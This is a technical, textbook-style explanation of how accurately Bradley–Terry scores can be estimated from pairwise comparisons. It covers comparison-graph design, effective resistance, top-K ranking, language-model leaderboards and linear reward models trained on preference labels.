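When annotators compare only two responses, every label measures the same gap between their scores. Among $N$ items there are $N(N-1)/2$ gaps, and most datasets contain labels for only a fraction of them. The Bradley–Terry model can still score every item by adding gaps along chains of comparisons, but the errors add up too. The accuracy of the scores depends on the number of labels and on the comparison graph, in which each item is a point and a line joins every two items that someone compared.

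### When the estimate exists

Ford's 1957 condition can be stated using a graph with an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison. The maximum-likelihood estimate exists and is unique exactly when this graph is strongly connected, meaning that every item can be reached from every other by following arrows. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, the three fitted scores are finite. If A had beaten C instead, no arrow would lead into A, and its fitted score would be infinite.

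Bong and Rinaldo (2022), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, describe two ways of violating the condition. One is the case from the previous section, in which one group won every comparison with the rest. The other is a disconnected comparison graph, in which nobody compared any item in one group with any item outside it. We can then add a constant to every score in that group without changing the likelihood, so we cannot tell how the group compares with the rest, however many comparisons we collect within each group.

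Real data often violate the condition. In *Rank Centrality*, Negahban, Oh and Shah (2012) ranked NASCAR drivers from the 2002 season by turning each finishing order into pairwise results. They dropped four of the 87 drivers before fitting because those four had come last in every race they entered, so no arrow led out of them. Even then, their method without a penalty put P. J. Jones and Scott Pruett in the top two places. Both had a high average finish but had entered only one race.

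The estimate can also fail to exist by chance under a good design. Suppose annotators compare ten equally good items once per pair, which takes 45 labels. Each item has a 1 in 512 chance of winning all nine of its comparisons and the same chance of losing all nine, so the estimate does not exist in about 4% of such datasets. With ten labels per pair, this practically never happens.

### From label noise to score error

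Let $m_{ij}$ be the number of labels on items $i$ and $j$, and let $p_{ij}$ be the true probability that $i$ wins. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero gives one equation for each item:

$$\sum_j m_{ij}\,\sigma(\hat r_i - \hat r_j) = W_i,$$

where $W_i$ is the number of comparisons that item $i$ won. The fitted scores make each item's predicted number of wins equal to its actual number. The true scores usually miss by some amount,

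$$\xi_i = W_i - \sum_j m_{ij}\,p_{ij},$$

which is the gradient of the log-likelihood at the true scores. It is a sum of independent terms, one for each label that involves item $i$. Each term averages zero and is never larger than 1 in size, so Bernstein's bound from the previous section applies.

We need the bound to hold for all $N$ items at once. A union bound does this by giving each item an equal share of the failure probability, $\delta/N$, and splitting that share between overestimates and underestimates. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every item satisfies

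$$|\xi_i| \le \sqrt{2V_i\ln(2N/\delta)} + \tfrac13\ln(2N/\delta), \qquad V_i = \sum_j m_{ij}\,p_{ij}(1-p_{ij}).$$

This is why most ranking bounds contain a factor of $\log N$. The factor grows slowly. At δ = 0.05, going from 10 items to 1,000 raises the square-root term by a third if $V_i$ stays the same.

The next step converts surplus wins into score errors. Write $u_i = \hat r_i - r_i$ for the error in item $i$'s score. Raising item $i$'s score slightly relative to item $j$'s raises its predicted wins over $j$ at the rate $w_{ij} = m_{ij}\,p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$, the number of labels on the pair times the information per label. For small errors,

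$$\xi_i \approx \sum_j w_{ij}(u_i - u_j), \qquad\text{or}\qquad \xi \approx \Lambda u.$$

The matrix Λ is the weighted Laplacian of the comparison graph, with diagonal entries $\sum_j w_{ij}$ and off-diagonal entries $-w_{ij}$. Adding a constant to every error leaves $\Lambda u$ unchanged, so Λ has no ordinary inverse. If we require the errors to sum to zero, the equation has a unique solution, $u \approx \Lambda^{+}\xi$, where $\Lambda^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse.

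With ten equally good items and ten labels on each of the 45 pairs, each item has 90 labels, so $V_i = 22.5$, and the bound on its surplus wins at δ = 0.05 is 18.4. Every $w_{ij}$ is 2.5, so Λ multiplies any vector of errors that sums to zero by 25. Every score is therefore within about 0.74 of its true value, and every gap between two scores is within 1.47 of its true value.

Bounding each item's error separately and then adding gives a looser bound than necessary. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, bound each gap directly, as a weighted sum of the noise in all the labels, and take the union bound over pairs. With Hoeffding's inequality, this lowers the bound in the example from 1.47 to 1.10, even though the union bound covers 45 pairs instead of ten items. The improvement is much larger in poorly connected graphs, because each chance win is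 also a chance loss for the opponent, so much of the noise cancels.

### Effective resistance

The typical size of the error has an exact counterpart in electrical circuits. The noise $\xi_i$ has variance $\sum_j w_{ij}$. Since every win for $i$ over $j$ is a loss for $j$, the covariance between $\xi_i$ and $\xi_j$ is $-w_{ij}$. These are the entries of Λ, so the covariance matrix of the noise is Λ itself. The covariance matrix of the score errors is then approximately $\Lambda^{+}\Lambda\Lambda^{+} = \Lambda^{+}$, and the variance of the estimated gap between $i$ and $j$ is

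$$\Omega_{ij} = \Lambda^{+}_{ii} + \Lambda^{+}_{jj} - 2\Lambda^{+}_{ij}.$$

If each line in the comparison graph is a resistor of resistance $1/w_{ij}$, then $\Omega_{ij}$ is the effective resistance between points $i$ and $j$, which is the resistance an ohmmeter would show between them. The resistance of a single line, $1/(m\,p(1-p))$, is the variance of a gap measured with $m$ direct labels, as shown in the previous section.

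Variances then combine like resistances in a circuit. They add along a chain, as for resistors in series. When two separate routes connect a pair, the reciprocals of their variances add, as for resistors in parallel. Suppose three items, A, B and C, are equally good and each pair has 50 labels. The estimated gap between A and B would have a variance of 0.08 from the direct labels alone and 0.16 from the route through C alone. Combining the two routes gives $1/(1/0.08 + 1/0.16) = 0.053$, so the labels that involve C cut the variance by a third. Han and colleagues prove that adding labels anywhere in the graph never raises the resistance between any two items, a result they call Rayleigh's monotonicity principle.

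### Ten items, 450 labels

The following table shows five ways to spread 450 labels over ten equally good items. The labels are divided evenly among the compared pairs, and each label has an information of 0.25. The standard errors are square roots of effective resistances.

| Comparison graph | Pairs compared | Labels per pair | Standard error, compared pair | Standard error, worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
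| All pairs | 45 | 10 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Star (one item against each other item) | 9 | 50 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Ring | 10 | 45 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Two groups of five, joined by one pair | 21 | about 21 | 0.27 within a group, 0.43 for the joining pair | 0.58 |
| Chain | 9 | 50 | 0.28 | 0.85 |

In the star, two outer items are two steps apart, and each step has a variance of 0.08, so the standard error of their difference is $\sqrt{0.16} = 0.40$. The ends of the chain are nine steps apart, which gives $\sqrt{0.72} = 0.85$. Linking the two ends to form a ring nearly halves the worst error with the same number of labels, because two routes then connect every pair.

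The fourth column hardly changes because the products $w_{ij}\Omega_{ij}$ over all compared pairs add up to $N-1$ for any graph. With equally good items, the average variance over the pairs that annotators labelled is therefore $4(N-1)/n$, or 0.08 here. Poor designs lose accuracy on the pairs that nobody compared, so a reward model or ranking may predict held-out labels from the compared pairs well but still order other pairs badly.

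### How the design affects total error

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) prove in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* that these patterns also hold for unequal items and larger errors. They study the minimax error, the smallest error that a method can guarantee for all true scores within a known distance $B$ of zero. For every connected graph, the minimax squared error in the gaps, averaged over the labelled comparisons, is of order $N/n$. Maximum likelihood achieves this order, so no method can improve on its worst-case error by more than a constant factor.

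The sum of squared errors over all the scores does depend on the graph. It is at least of order $N^2/n$, and Shah and colleagues bound it from above by a multiple of $N/(\lambda n)$, where λ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian with each pair weighted by its share of the labels. This eigenvalue is zero for a disconnected graph and small when few labels join two large groups. The upper bound matches the lower one if all pairs get the same number of labels, if one item is the hub of a star, or if the graph is an expander. Expanders are sparse graphs that compare each item with a fixed number of others but leave no large group weakly linked to the rest. A complete design needs at least one label for each of the $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, so Shah and colleagues recommend an expander when there are many items and few labels.

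For chains, rings and pairs of groups joined by a single link, Shah and colleagues' lower bound rises to order $N^3/n$ and their upper bound to $N^4/n$. Adding up the resistances in a chain of equally good items gives about $\tfrac23 N^3/n$, the same order as the lower bound. Shah and colleagues conjectured that resistance-type formulas give the true rate in general. Bong and Rinaldo note that a 2019 analysis by Hendrickx and colleagues attains the lower rate for the graphs where the two bounds disagreed. Shah and colleagues also ran simulations with six ways of choosing the true scores. In all six, the error was lowest on the complete graph and the star, and highest on the chain and the two linked groups.

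### Rank Centrality and random comparisons

Rank Centrality, the spectral method of Negahban and colleagues, is an alternative to maximum likelihood for turning comparisons into scores. It uses a random walk from item to item. Two items are opponents if annotators compared them. Let $d$ be the largest number of opponents that any item has. From item $i$, the walk picks each opponent with probability $1/d$. If it picks $j$, it moves there with probability equal to $j$'s share of the labels on that pair. In all other cases it stays at $i$. An item's score is the long-run fraction of time the walk spends on it.

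This works because the flows between any two items balance when the walker's time on each item is proportional to its strength. The strength of item $i$ is $s_i = e^{r_i}$, so $j$ beats $i$ with probability $s_j/(s_i+s_j)$. The flow from $i$ to $j$ is then proportional to $s_i s_j/(s_i+s_j)$, and so is the flow back. With unlimited labels, the long-run fractions of time are therefore exactly proportional to the strengths. Counting each item's share of wins lacks this property, since an item that faced weak opponents wins more often. In the simulations with 400 items, the error of the win-share method levelled off as the number of labels per pair grew, while Rank Centrality and maximum likelihood performed almost identically.

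Negahban and colleagues prove an error bound for random designs, in which each pair has the same independent chance of being in the comparison graph and all chosen pairs get the same number of labels. Rewritten in terms of the total number of labels $n$, the bound on the relative error in the strengths is

$$\frac{\|\hat s - s\|}{\|s\|} \le 8C\,e^{5R/2}\sqrt{\frac{N\ln N}{2n}},$$

with both lists of strengths scaled to sum to one, and with $R$ the gap between the best and the worst item. It shows that the labels needed per item grow only logarithmically with the number of items, which is nearly the slowest growth possible. A random graph on $N$ items is likely to leave someone uncompared unless it contains about $\tfrac12 N\ln N$ pairs.

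The theorem's constants are too large for planning how many comparisons to collect. With $C = 8$, which makes the failure probability $10/N$, the theorem requires annotators to compare each item with at least $640\ln N$ others on average. This is impossible with fewer than about 5,500 items. Negahban and colleagues' simulations suggest that far fewer comparisons are enough.

### The worst item and the top K

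A bound on the total squared error only weakly limits the error on the item a developer is about to choose, because all the error might be on that item. For a random design with a bounded score range, the total squared error of maximum likelihood is of order $N^2/n$. Spread evenly, that would be an error of about $\sqrt{N/n}$ per item. But the total alone cannot rule out an error of order $N/\sqrt n$ on the top item, which is $\sqrt N$ times larger.

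Chen, Fan and colleagues (2017) close this gap in *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking*. They show that the worst item's squared relative error in strength is at most of order $N\ln N/n$ for Rank Centrality and for maximum likelihood with a small penalty on large scores. The worst item's squared error is only about $\ln N$ times the average item's.

The proof is difficult because an item's error depends on both the noise in its own labels and its opponents' errors, which depend partly on the same labels. A leave-one-out argument avoids this circularity by introducing, for each item, an imaginary fit in which that item's labels take their expected values. The scores in the imaginary fit are independent of the item's real labels, so a standard concentration bound applies to the two together. The imaginary fit also stays close to the real one, since one item's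 labels are a small part of the data.

Bounding the largest error in any item's estimated strength makes it possible to identify the $K$ best items exactly. The hard part is telling the $K$-th item from the next one. Let $D$ be the difference between their strengths, divided by the largest strength of any item. Chen, Fan and colleagues show that both methods find the right set with high probability once $n$ exceeds a constant times $N\ln N/D^2$. Yuxin Chen and Changho Suh proved in 2015 that no method can succeed with a smaller order of labels when the score range is fixed. The theorem of Chen, Fan and colleagues also requires labels on only a share of pairs of order $\ln N/N$, while earlier work on the spectral method required order $\sqrt{\ln N/N}$. Leaving out constants, these shares are 0.7% and 8% for 1,000 items.

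Two methods may share an order of magnitude and still differ by a constant factor, and here they do. Chen, Gao and Zhang (2021), in *Partial Recovery for Top-k Ranking*, compare the leading constants. Let Δ be the score gap between the last item in the top $K$ and the next one. Maximum likelihood identifies the set once the number of labels per item, $2n/N$, exceeds roughly

$$\frac{2V\left(\sqrt{\ln K}+\sqrt{\ln(N-K)}\right)^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

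$V$ measures how noisy a single label is. For nearly equal items it is 4, the reciprocal of the information per label. The square roots appear because the gap must exceed the sum of the largest underestimate among the $K$ good items and the largest overestimate among the $N-K$ others. These two errors grow roughly as $\sqrt{\log K}$ and $\sqrt{\log(N-K)}$.

The spectral method has the same formula with a larger $V$ whenever the score range is positive, and Chen, Gao and Zhang prove that no method can improve on the constant for maximum likelihood. The methods differ because the random walk's long-run balance weights the noise from each label on items $i$ and $j$ by $s_i + s_j$, so labels that involve strong items count for more. Maximum likelihood weights every label's noise equally. The two methods agree when all items are about equally strong, which explains why they performed alike in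 earlier simulations by Chen, Fan and colleagues. Those simulations used only two strengths, one for the top items and one for the rest, and that case behaves like a score range of zero as the number of items grows.

Chen, Gao and Zhang also analyze maximum likelihood without a penalty. Previous proofs needed one to keep the likelihood curved, although people who fit these models often omit it. They also bound the fraction of items placed on the wrong side of the top-K cut, a more realistic target than a perfect top-K list.

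### How the score range enters

All these bounds get worse as the score range grows, for two reasons. A label on a lopsided pair carries little information, as the previous section showed. And an item that trails all the others by $R$ wins only about one comparison in $e^R$, so it typically needs about $e^R$ comparisons to get its first win. Until then, its estimated score is minus infinity.

The theorems differ widely in how many labels they require for the same range $R$. When two items differ by $R = 3$, or about 520 Elo points, each label carries 5.5 times less information than it would for equal items, so measuring that gap directly takes 5.5 times as many labels. In Shah and colleagues' bound, where $R = 2B$, the number of labels needed for a given accuracy grows as $1/\gamma^2$, where $\gamma = \sigma'(R)$ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the allowed range. This factor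 is 31 times larger at $R = 3$ than at $R = 0$. In Negahban and colleagues' bound, the number of labels grows as $e^{5R}$, which is about 3.3 million at $R = 3$. Some of these factors reflect the methods of proof more than the difficulty of the problem.

Bong and Rinaldo tighten the bound by replacing the score range with the score gaps between items that annotators compared. They weight the comparison graph by information, as Λ does, instead of counting labels and multiplying by a worst-case factor. In their example, $N$ items have scores evenly spaced from $-B$ to $B$, and annotators compare only items close to each other in the ranking, so the low information from comparing the strongest and weakest items doesn't affect the bound. If $B$ grows like $\sqrt{\ln N}$, as it would for scores from a normal distribution, Shah and colleagues' bound requires the labels per pair to grow faster than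 $e^{8\sqrt{\ln N}}\ln N$, while Bong and Rinaldo's requires only $(\ln N)^{5/2}$. At $N = 100$, these expressions are about 130 million and 45, leaving constants aside. In Bong and Rinaldo's simulations with 100 items and five labels per compared pair, the error grew with $B$ much as their bound predicts and far more slowly than Shah and colleagues' bound.

Shah and colleagues' estimator always exists because it searches only among scores within $B$ of zero, but its user has to know $B$ in advance. Bong and Rinaldo study the ordinary estimate, which has no such limit and may not exist, and they give a condition under which it probably does. If the second-smallest eigenvalue of Λ is at least $2\ln N$, the chance that Ford's condition fails is at most $2/\sqrt N$. In the ten-item example, the eigenvalue is 25 for the all-pairs design and 12.5 for the star, both well above the threshold of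 4.6. The eigenvalue condition is far from necessary, though. The chain's eigenvalue is only 1.2, but its estimate fails to exist only if all 50 labels on some link agree, which has a chance of less than one in a trillion.

### Error bounds for any comparison graph

Random designs are convenient for proofs and rare in practice. Popular items attract more comparisons, and items arrive and leave at different times. Han and colleagues, in a paper dated October 2026, bound the error of every gap for any fixed comparison graph. For a large number of items, and if λ₂, the second-smallest eigenvalue of Λ, is much larger than $(\ln N)^2$, then with probability at least $1 - N^{-2}$ every pair satisfies

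$$|\hat\Delta_{ij} - \Delta_{ij}| \le C\left(\sqrt{e^{R}\,\Omega_{ij}\ln N} + \frac{e^{R}(\ln N)^2}{\lambda_2}\right),$$

where $C$ is a fixed constant and $R$ is again the gap between the best and the worst item, which the theorem assumes stays bounded as $N$ grows.

The term with $\Omega_{ij}$ is the standard error of that gap, enlarged to cover all pairs at once and to allow for lopsided comparisons. The term with $\lambda_2$ covers the error in the approximation $\xi \approx \Lambda u$, which treats the logistic curve as a straight line near each true gap. Earlier results of this type also depended on the ratio of the most to the fewest comparisons per item, or required conditions on the graph that are hard to check. Here one item may have thousands of labels and another only a few dozen, provided the graph is well connected.

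If the approximation error is small compared with the standard error, the estimated gap is approximately normal with variance $\Omega_{ij}$, which justifies the usual confidence interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side. Han and colleagues also construct a case in which the interval fails. Two hubs are each compared $L$ times with every one of the other $N-2$ items, but never with each other. If one hub scores $\ln 2$ above those items and the other $\ln 2$ below, the standard error of the gap between the hubs is $3/\sqrt{(N-2)L}$, and a bias of $3/(4L)$ exaggerates the gap. With $N-2 = 1{,}000$ and $L = 50$, the standard error is 0.013 and the bias is 0.015. The bias arises because each of the thousand intermediate scores is uncertain, and the small errors this causes are all in the same direction. Adding more intermediate items reduces the standard error but not the bias.

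### Leaderboards of language models

Public leaderboards rank language models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to votes. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena), the best-known leaderboard, a visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one. The models are the items, and each vote is a label. Leaderboards normally report scores on the Elo scale, where a Bradley–Terry score gap of 1 is about 174 Elo points.

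A lead of 10 Elo points corresponds to a score gap of 0.058 and a win probability of 51.4%. Ordering two such models by direct votes with a 5% failure probability takes about 7,200 votes by the Chernoff bound and roughly 3,300 by the exact binomial calculation.

Most of the votes on a model, however, come from comparisons with other opponents. Han and colleagues show that in a well-connected graph with one label per compared pair, the resistance between two items, before weighting by information, is close to $1/n_i + 1/n_j$, where $n_i$ and $n_j$ are the numbers of labels on each item. If each vote counts as a label, the variance of the gap between two models of similar strength is about $4/n_i + 4/n_j$. The table assumes that both models have the same number of votes.

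| Votes per model | Standard error of the gap (Elo points) | Smallest lead that a 95% interval separates from zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15.5 | 30 |
| 3,000 | 9.0 | 18 |
| 10,000 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 30,000 | 2.8 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 1.6 | 3 |

If one model has far fewer votes than the other, the precision of the gap between their scores depends mostly on the smaller count. The gap between a newcomer with 1,000 votes and an established model with 50,000 has a standard error of about 11 points, and collecting more votes on the established model would barely reduce it. The models with the fewest votes also have the most scattered scores, so they are more likely than others of the same quality to appear at either end of the table, like the two NASCAR drivers.

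The table's last column applies to a single pair chosen before seeing the results. Claiming that the leader beats each of 99 rivals, with a 5% chance of any mistake, requires a lead of about 3.3 standard errors over each, or 16 points at 10,000 votes per model. Identifying the exact top ten of 100 nearly equal models is harder still. If the tenth and eleventh are 10 points apart, Chen, Gao and Zhang's formula gives a requirement of about 32,000 votes per model, or 1.6 million in total.

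Deleting a few votes can also reverse a small lead. Suppose 100 nearly equal models have 10,000 votes each, half a million votes in total, and the leader is one point ahead of the runner-up. Deleting a vote that the leader won against the runner-up lowers the leader's score and raises the runner-up's, which narrows the lead by about 0.07 points. Deleting 15 such votes therefore reverses the top two places. The one-point lead is only a fifth of its standard error, so readers could see from the interval that the order is uncertain, but they can't see this in a table that prints ranks without intervals.

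Selective publication adds an error that a confidence interval for a single model does not cover. Suppose a developer enters ten equally good variants of a model and publishes only the one with the highest score. With 1,000 votes each, a variant's score has a standard error of about 11 points, and the highest of the ten scores will on average be 1.5 standard errors, or about 17 points, too high. With 10,000 votes each, the average excess falls to about 5 points. Scoring the chosen variant only on new votes removes this excess.

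As models retire and new ones replace them, the comparison graph gets longer, because two models that were never available at the same time can only be compared through models that overlapped with both. Over several generations the graph begins to resemble the chain, and errors build up in the estimated gap between old and new models even when each has thousands of votes against its contemporaries. Keeping a few old models available as opponents adds shortcuts, much as joining the ends turned the chain into a ring.

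## Reward models that are linear in known features

Ranking ten items or a hundred chatbots works because every item appears in many comparisons. In a preference dataset for a language model, each response may appear in only one. A developer might collect two responses to each of 100,000 prompts and one label for each pair, so the comparison graph consists of 100,000 disconnected pairs. If every response had its own free score, maximum likelihood would make the gap between the two scores in each pair infinite, because the pair's only label favors one response. There would also be no scores for responses outside the dataset, which are the ones a trained policy will produce.

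A reward model avoids both problems by computing the score from features of the prompt and the response. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of $d$ known features:

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \theta\cdot\phi(x,y) = \theta_1\phi_1(x,y) + \dots + \theta_d\phi_d(x,y).$$

Every label now helps estimate the same $d$ weights. Zhu and colleagues take φ to be the output of a pretrained language model with its last layer removed, so θ is a new last layer. They keep φ fixed, although developers usually train the whole network.

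### Logistic regression on feature differences

In comparison $i$, the annotator chooses between responses $a_i$ and $b_i$ to the prompt $x_i$. Let $z_i = \phi(x_i,a_i) - \phi(x_i,b_i)$ be the difference between their features. The score gap is $\theta\cdot z_i$, so the annotator chooses $a_i$ with probability $\sigma(\theta\cdot z_i)$. This is logistic regression with the feature differences as inputs and no intercept.

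Suppose a reward model has two features, correctness (1 or 0) and length in hundreds of words, with weights 2 and −0.5. The features of a correct 300-word answer and an incorrect 100-word answer differ by $z = (1, 2)$. The reward gap is $2 - 1 = 1$, so the model gives the correct answer a 73% chance of being preferred. A feature that depends only on the prompt, such as its topic, cancels in the subtraction, so its weight can't be estimated from any number of labels.

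A table of scores is the special case in which each item has its own feature, equal to 1 for that item and 0 for all others. Then $d$ is the number of items.

### What the error norm measures

The usual summary of which comparisons a dataset contains is the data covariance,

$$\Sigma = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n z_i z_i^\top.$$

For a table of scores, this is the Laplacian of the comparison graph with each pair weighted by its share of the labels. Let $u = \hat\theta - \theta^\star$ be the error in the fitted weights. Its length in the norm that Σ defines is

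$$\|u\|_\Sigma = \sqrt{u^\top\Sigma u} = \sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (u\cdot z_i)^2}.$$

Since $u\cdot z_i$ is the error in the estimated score gap of pair $i$, this norm is the root-mean-square error of the estimated score gaps over the pairs that annotators compared.

The norm nearly ignores directions that few comparisons tested. Suppose 999 of 1,000 pairs differ by one unit of length only, and a single pair differs in correctness only. An error of 5 in the weight for correctness then adds only $5/\sqrt{1000} = 0.16$ to the norm. But on a new pair that differs in correctness, the estimated gap is wrong by 5. To bound the error on a new pair with feature difference $z$, we can use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

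$$|u\cdot z| \le \|z\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}\,\|u\|_\Sigma.$$

The multiplier $\|z\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$ is about 32 for the untested direction in the example and 1 for a pair of responses that differ in length. Its square always averages $d$ over the training pairs. A policy can favor responses for which the multiplier is large, so a small $\|u\|_\Sigma$ does not guarantee a good policy.

### The error bound and its proof

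The main result of Zhu and colleagues for pairwise labels is their Lemma 3.1. It assumes that the labels are independent and follow the Bradley–Terry model with weights $\theta^\star$. It also assumes that every allowed weight vector gives every compared pair a score gap between $-R$ and $R$, and that the fit searches only among these weights. If Σ has an inverse, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

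$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^\star\|_\Sigma \le \frac{C}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\gamma = \sigma'(R)$ is the smallest slope and $C$ is a fixed constant. The proof follows the same path as the ranking bounds, from noise in the gradient to error in the scores.

Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the average logistic loss over the $n$ labels. The estimate $\hat\theta$ minimises $\ell$, so it fits the labels at least as well as the true parameter $\theta^\star$ does, meaning $\ell(\hat\theta) \le \ell(\theta^\star)$.

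**The loss is curved.** The matrix of second derivatives of $\ell$ is

$$\nabla^2\ell(\theta) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma'(\theta\cdot z_i)\,z_i z_i^\top.$$

Each slope is at least γ, so the loss curves by at least $\gamma\|v\|_\Sigma^2$ in any direction $v$. With $g = \nabla\ell(\theta^\star)$, Taylor's theorem gives

$$\ell(\hat\theta) \ge \ell(\theta^\star) + g\cdot u + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|u\|_\Sigma^2.$$

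Since $\ell(\hat\theta) \le \ell(\theta^\star)$, it follows that $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|u\|_\Sigma^2 \le -g\cdot u$. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the right-hand side is at most $\|g\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}\|u\|_\Sigma$. Dividing by $\|u\|_\Sigma$ leaves

$$\|u\|_\Sigma \le \frac{2}{\gamma}\,\|g\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}.$$

**The gradient at the truth is pure noise.** Let $y_i$ be the label, $p_i$ the true win probability and $\varepsilon_i = y_i - p_i$. Then

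$$g = -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \varepsilon_i z_i.$$

The $\varepsilon_i$ are independent, average zero and never exceed 1 in size.

**The noise concentrates.** Collect the $\varepsilon_i$ in a vector with $n$ entries. Substituting the definition of Σ gives $\|g\|^2_{\Sigma^{-1}} = \|P\varepsilon\|^2/n$, where $P$ projects the noise onto the $d$-dimensional space of patterns that the features can reproduce. Most of the noise lies outside this space and does no harm. The diagonal entries of $P$ add up to $d$ and each $\varepsilon_i$ has variance at most ¼, so $\|g\|^2_{\Sigma^{-1}}$ averages at most $d/(4n)$. Daniel Hsu, Sham Kakade and Tong Zhang proved a Bernstein-type inequality for squared lengths of this kind in 2012. It shows that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

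$$\|g\|^2_{\Sigma^{-1}} \le \frac{d + 2\sqrt{d\ln(1/\delta)} + 2\ln(1/\delta)}{4n}.$$

Combining this with the curvature step proves the lemma, with $C$ no larger than 1.62.

If the comparisons leave some direction untested, Σ has no inverse. Zhu and colleagues then measure the error with $\Sigma + \lambda I$ for a small positive λ, which adds a multiple of $\lambda B^2$ under the square root, where $B$ is the largest allowed length of θ. This changes the bound by at most a constant factor if λ is about $(d+\ln(1/\delta))/(B^2\gamma^2 n)$. In an untested direction, though, the bound gives no information beyond the assumption that θ has length at most $B$.

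The published statement of Lemma 3.1 seems to contain an error in γ. Zhu and colleagues assume that feature vectors have length at most $L$ and weight vectors length at most $B$, so each score lies between $-LB$ and $LB$, and two scores can differ by up to $2LB$. The statement evaluates γ at $LB$, but the proof uses $2LB$, as does their Theorem 4.2 on rankings. The assumptions justify only $2LB$, so $R = 2LB$ is the right value. If $LB = 1.5$, this correction lowers γ from 0.149 to 0.045 and increases the number of labels needed for the same bound 11-fold.

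### The cost of a wide score range

The bound is proportional to $1/\gamma$, so the number of labels needed for a given accuracy grows as $1/\gamma^2$. The table uses 10 features, $\delta = 0.05$ and $C = 1$.

| Score range R | Smallest slope γ | Bound with 1,000 labels | Labels for a bound of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.58 | 1,300 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 2.5 | 25,000 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 17 | 1.2 million |

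A reward model with all its weights set to zero is a useful baseline because it needs no labels and its error is at most $R$. With 1,000 labels, the bound is well below $R$ at range 1, just below it at range 3, and useless at range 5. Large feature sets cause the same problem. With 4,096 frozen features, a common width for a language model's last layer, and 100,000 labels, the bound is 1.03 at range 1, which is no better than zero weights.

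The bound is this loose because the proof combines two worst cases that can't occur in the same pair. The slope of the logistic curve is smallest at the largest gap, while label noise is greatest when the gap is zero. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the slope at a pair's gap, $p_i(1-p_i)$, is also the variance of its label, so a pair with a large gap adds little noise as well as little information.

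To take advantage of this, weight each pair by its information and define

$$H = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n p_i(1-p_i)\,z_i z_i^\top.$$

For a table of scores, $nH$ is the weighted Laplacian Λ of the previous section. By the same argument as there, the covariance matrix of the weight error is about $H^{-1}/n$ when there are many labels, and $\|u\|_H^2$ averages about $d/n$. Since every weight $p_i(1-p_i)$ is at least γ, $\|u\|_\Sigma$ is at most $\|u\|_H/\sqrt\gamma$. The typical error is therefore at most about

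$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{\gamma n}}.$$

The number of labels needed now grows as $1/\gamma$ rather than $1/\gamma^2$, so increasing the range from 1 to 5 multiplies it by 30 instead of 875. If most compared pairs have similar rewards, the error is smaller still, because $H$ then contains few small weights.

### Labels chosen after earlier labels

The proof of Lemma 3.1 also assumes that the choice of pairs does not depend on the labels. If a developer picks the next pair after seeing earlier labels, the projection $P$ depends on the noise it projects, and the inequality of Hsu and colleagues no longer applies. Stopping data collection when the results look good enough creates the same problem.

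Self-normalised bounds solve this problem. They limit the size of a sum of noise terms relative to the spread of the inputs observed so far, and they hold simultaneously for all sample sizes. *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (2011) gave the version that most later work builds on. Its proof extends Chernoff's method, as the case of a single feature shows.

Let $G = \sum \varepsilon_i z_i$ and $V = \sum z_i^2$ after some number of labels. Each $\varepsilon_i$ lies in an interval of width 1, so by a lemma of Hoeffding the average of $e^{\xi\varepsilon_i z_i}$ is at most $e^{\xi^2 z_i^2/8}$ for any number ξ. The quantity

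$$M(\xi) = e^{\xi G - \xi^2 V/8}$$

therefore starts at 1, and each new label leaves its expected value the same or lowers it. This remains true if $z_i$ depends on earlier labels. Chernoff's method would now choose the best exponent ξ, but the best choice depends on $G$, which nobody knows in advance. The proof instead averages $M(\xi)$ over all ξ, with a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance $4/\lambda$ as the weight. The result is

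$$\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{V+\lambda}}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{2G^2}{V+\lambda}\right).$$

Ville's inequality extends Markov's inequality to whole sequences. It says that a nonnegative quantity that starts at 1 and never rises on average has a chance of at most δ of ever reaching $1/\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, therefore, at every sample size,

$$\frac{G^2}{V+\lambda} \le \frac14\ln\frac{V+\lambda}{\lambda\,\delta^2}.$$

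With $d$ features, $V$ becomes the matrix $\sum z_i z_i^\top$. The general inequality, as *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability* (2023) states it, replaces the ratio inside the logarithm with a ratio of determinants. In terms of labels, it becomes

$$\|G\|^2_{(V+\lambda I)^{-1}} \le \frac14\ln\frac{\det(V+\lambda I)}{\lambda^d\,\delta^2}.$$

If the feature differences have length at most 1, the logarithm is at most $d\ln(1+n/(d\lambda)) + 2\ln(1/\delta)$, so allowing adaptive choices increases the bound by a factor that grows with $\ln n$. With 10 features, 1,000 labels, δ = 0.05 and λ = 1, this bound on the noise is about 1.4 times the bound for a fixed design.

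### Combining adaptive choices with small variances

The 2011 inequality treats every label as if it had the largest possible variance. *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (Faury, Abeille and colleagues, 2020) replaces it with a Bernstein-type version that uses each label's own variance. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks an action and sees a reward for that action only. In the logistic version, the reward is binary and the probability that it equals 1 is a logistic function of a weighted sum of features, so the mathematics is the same as for preference labels.

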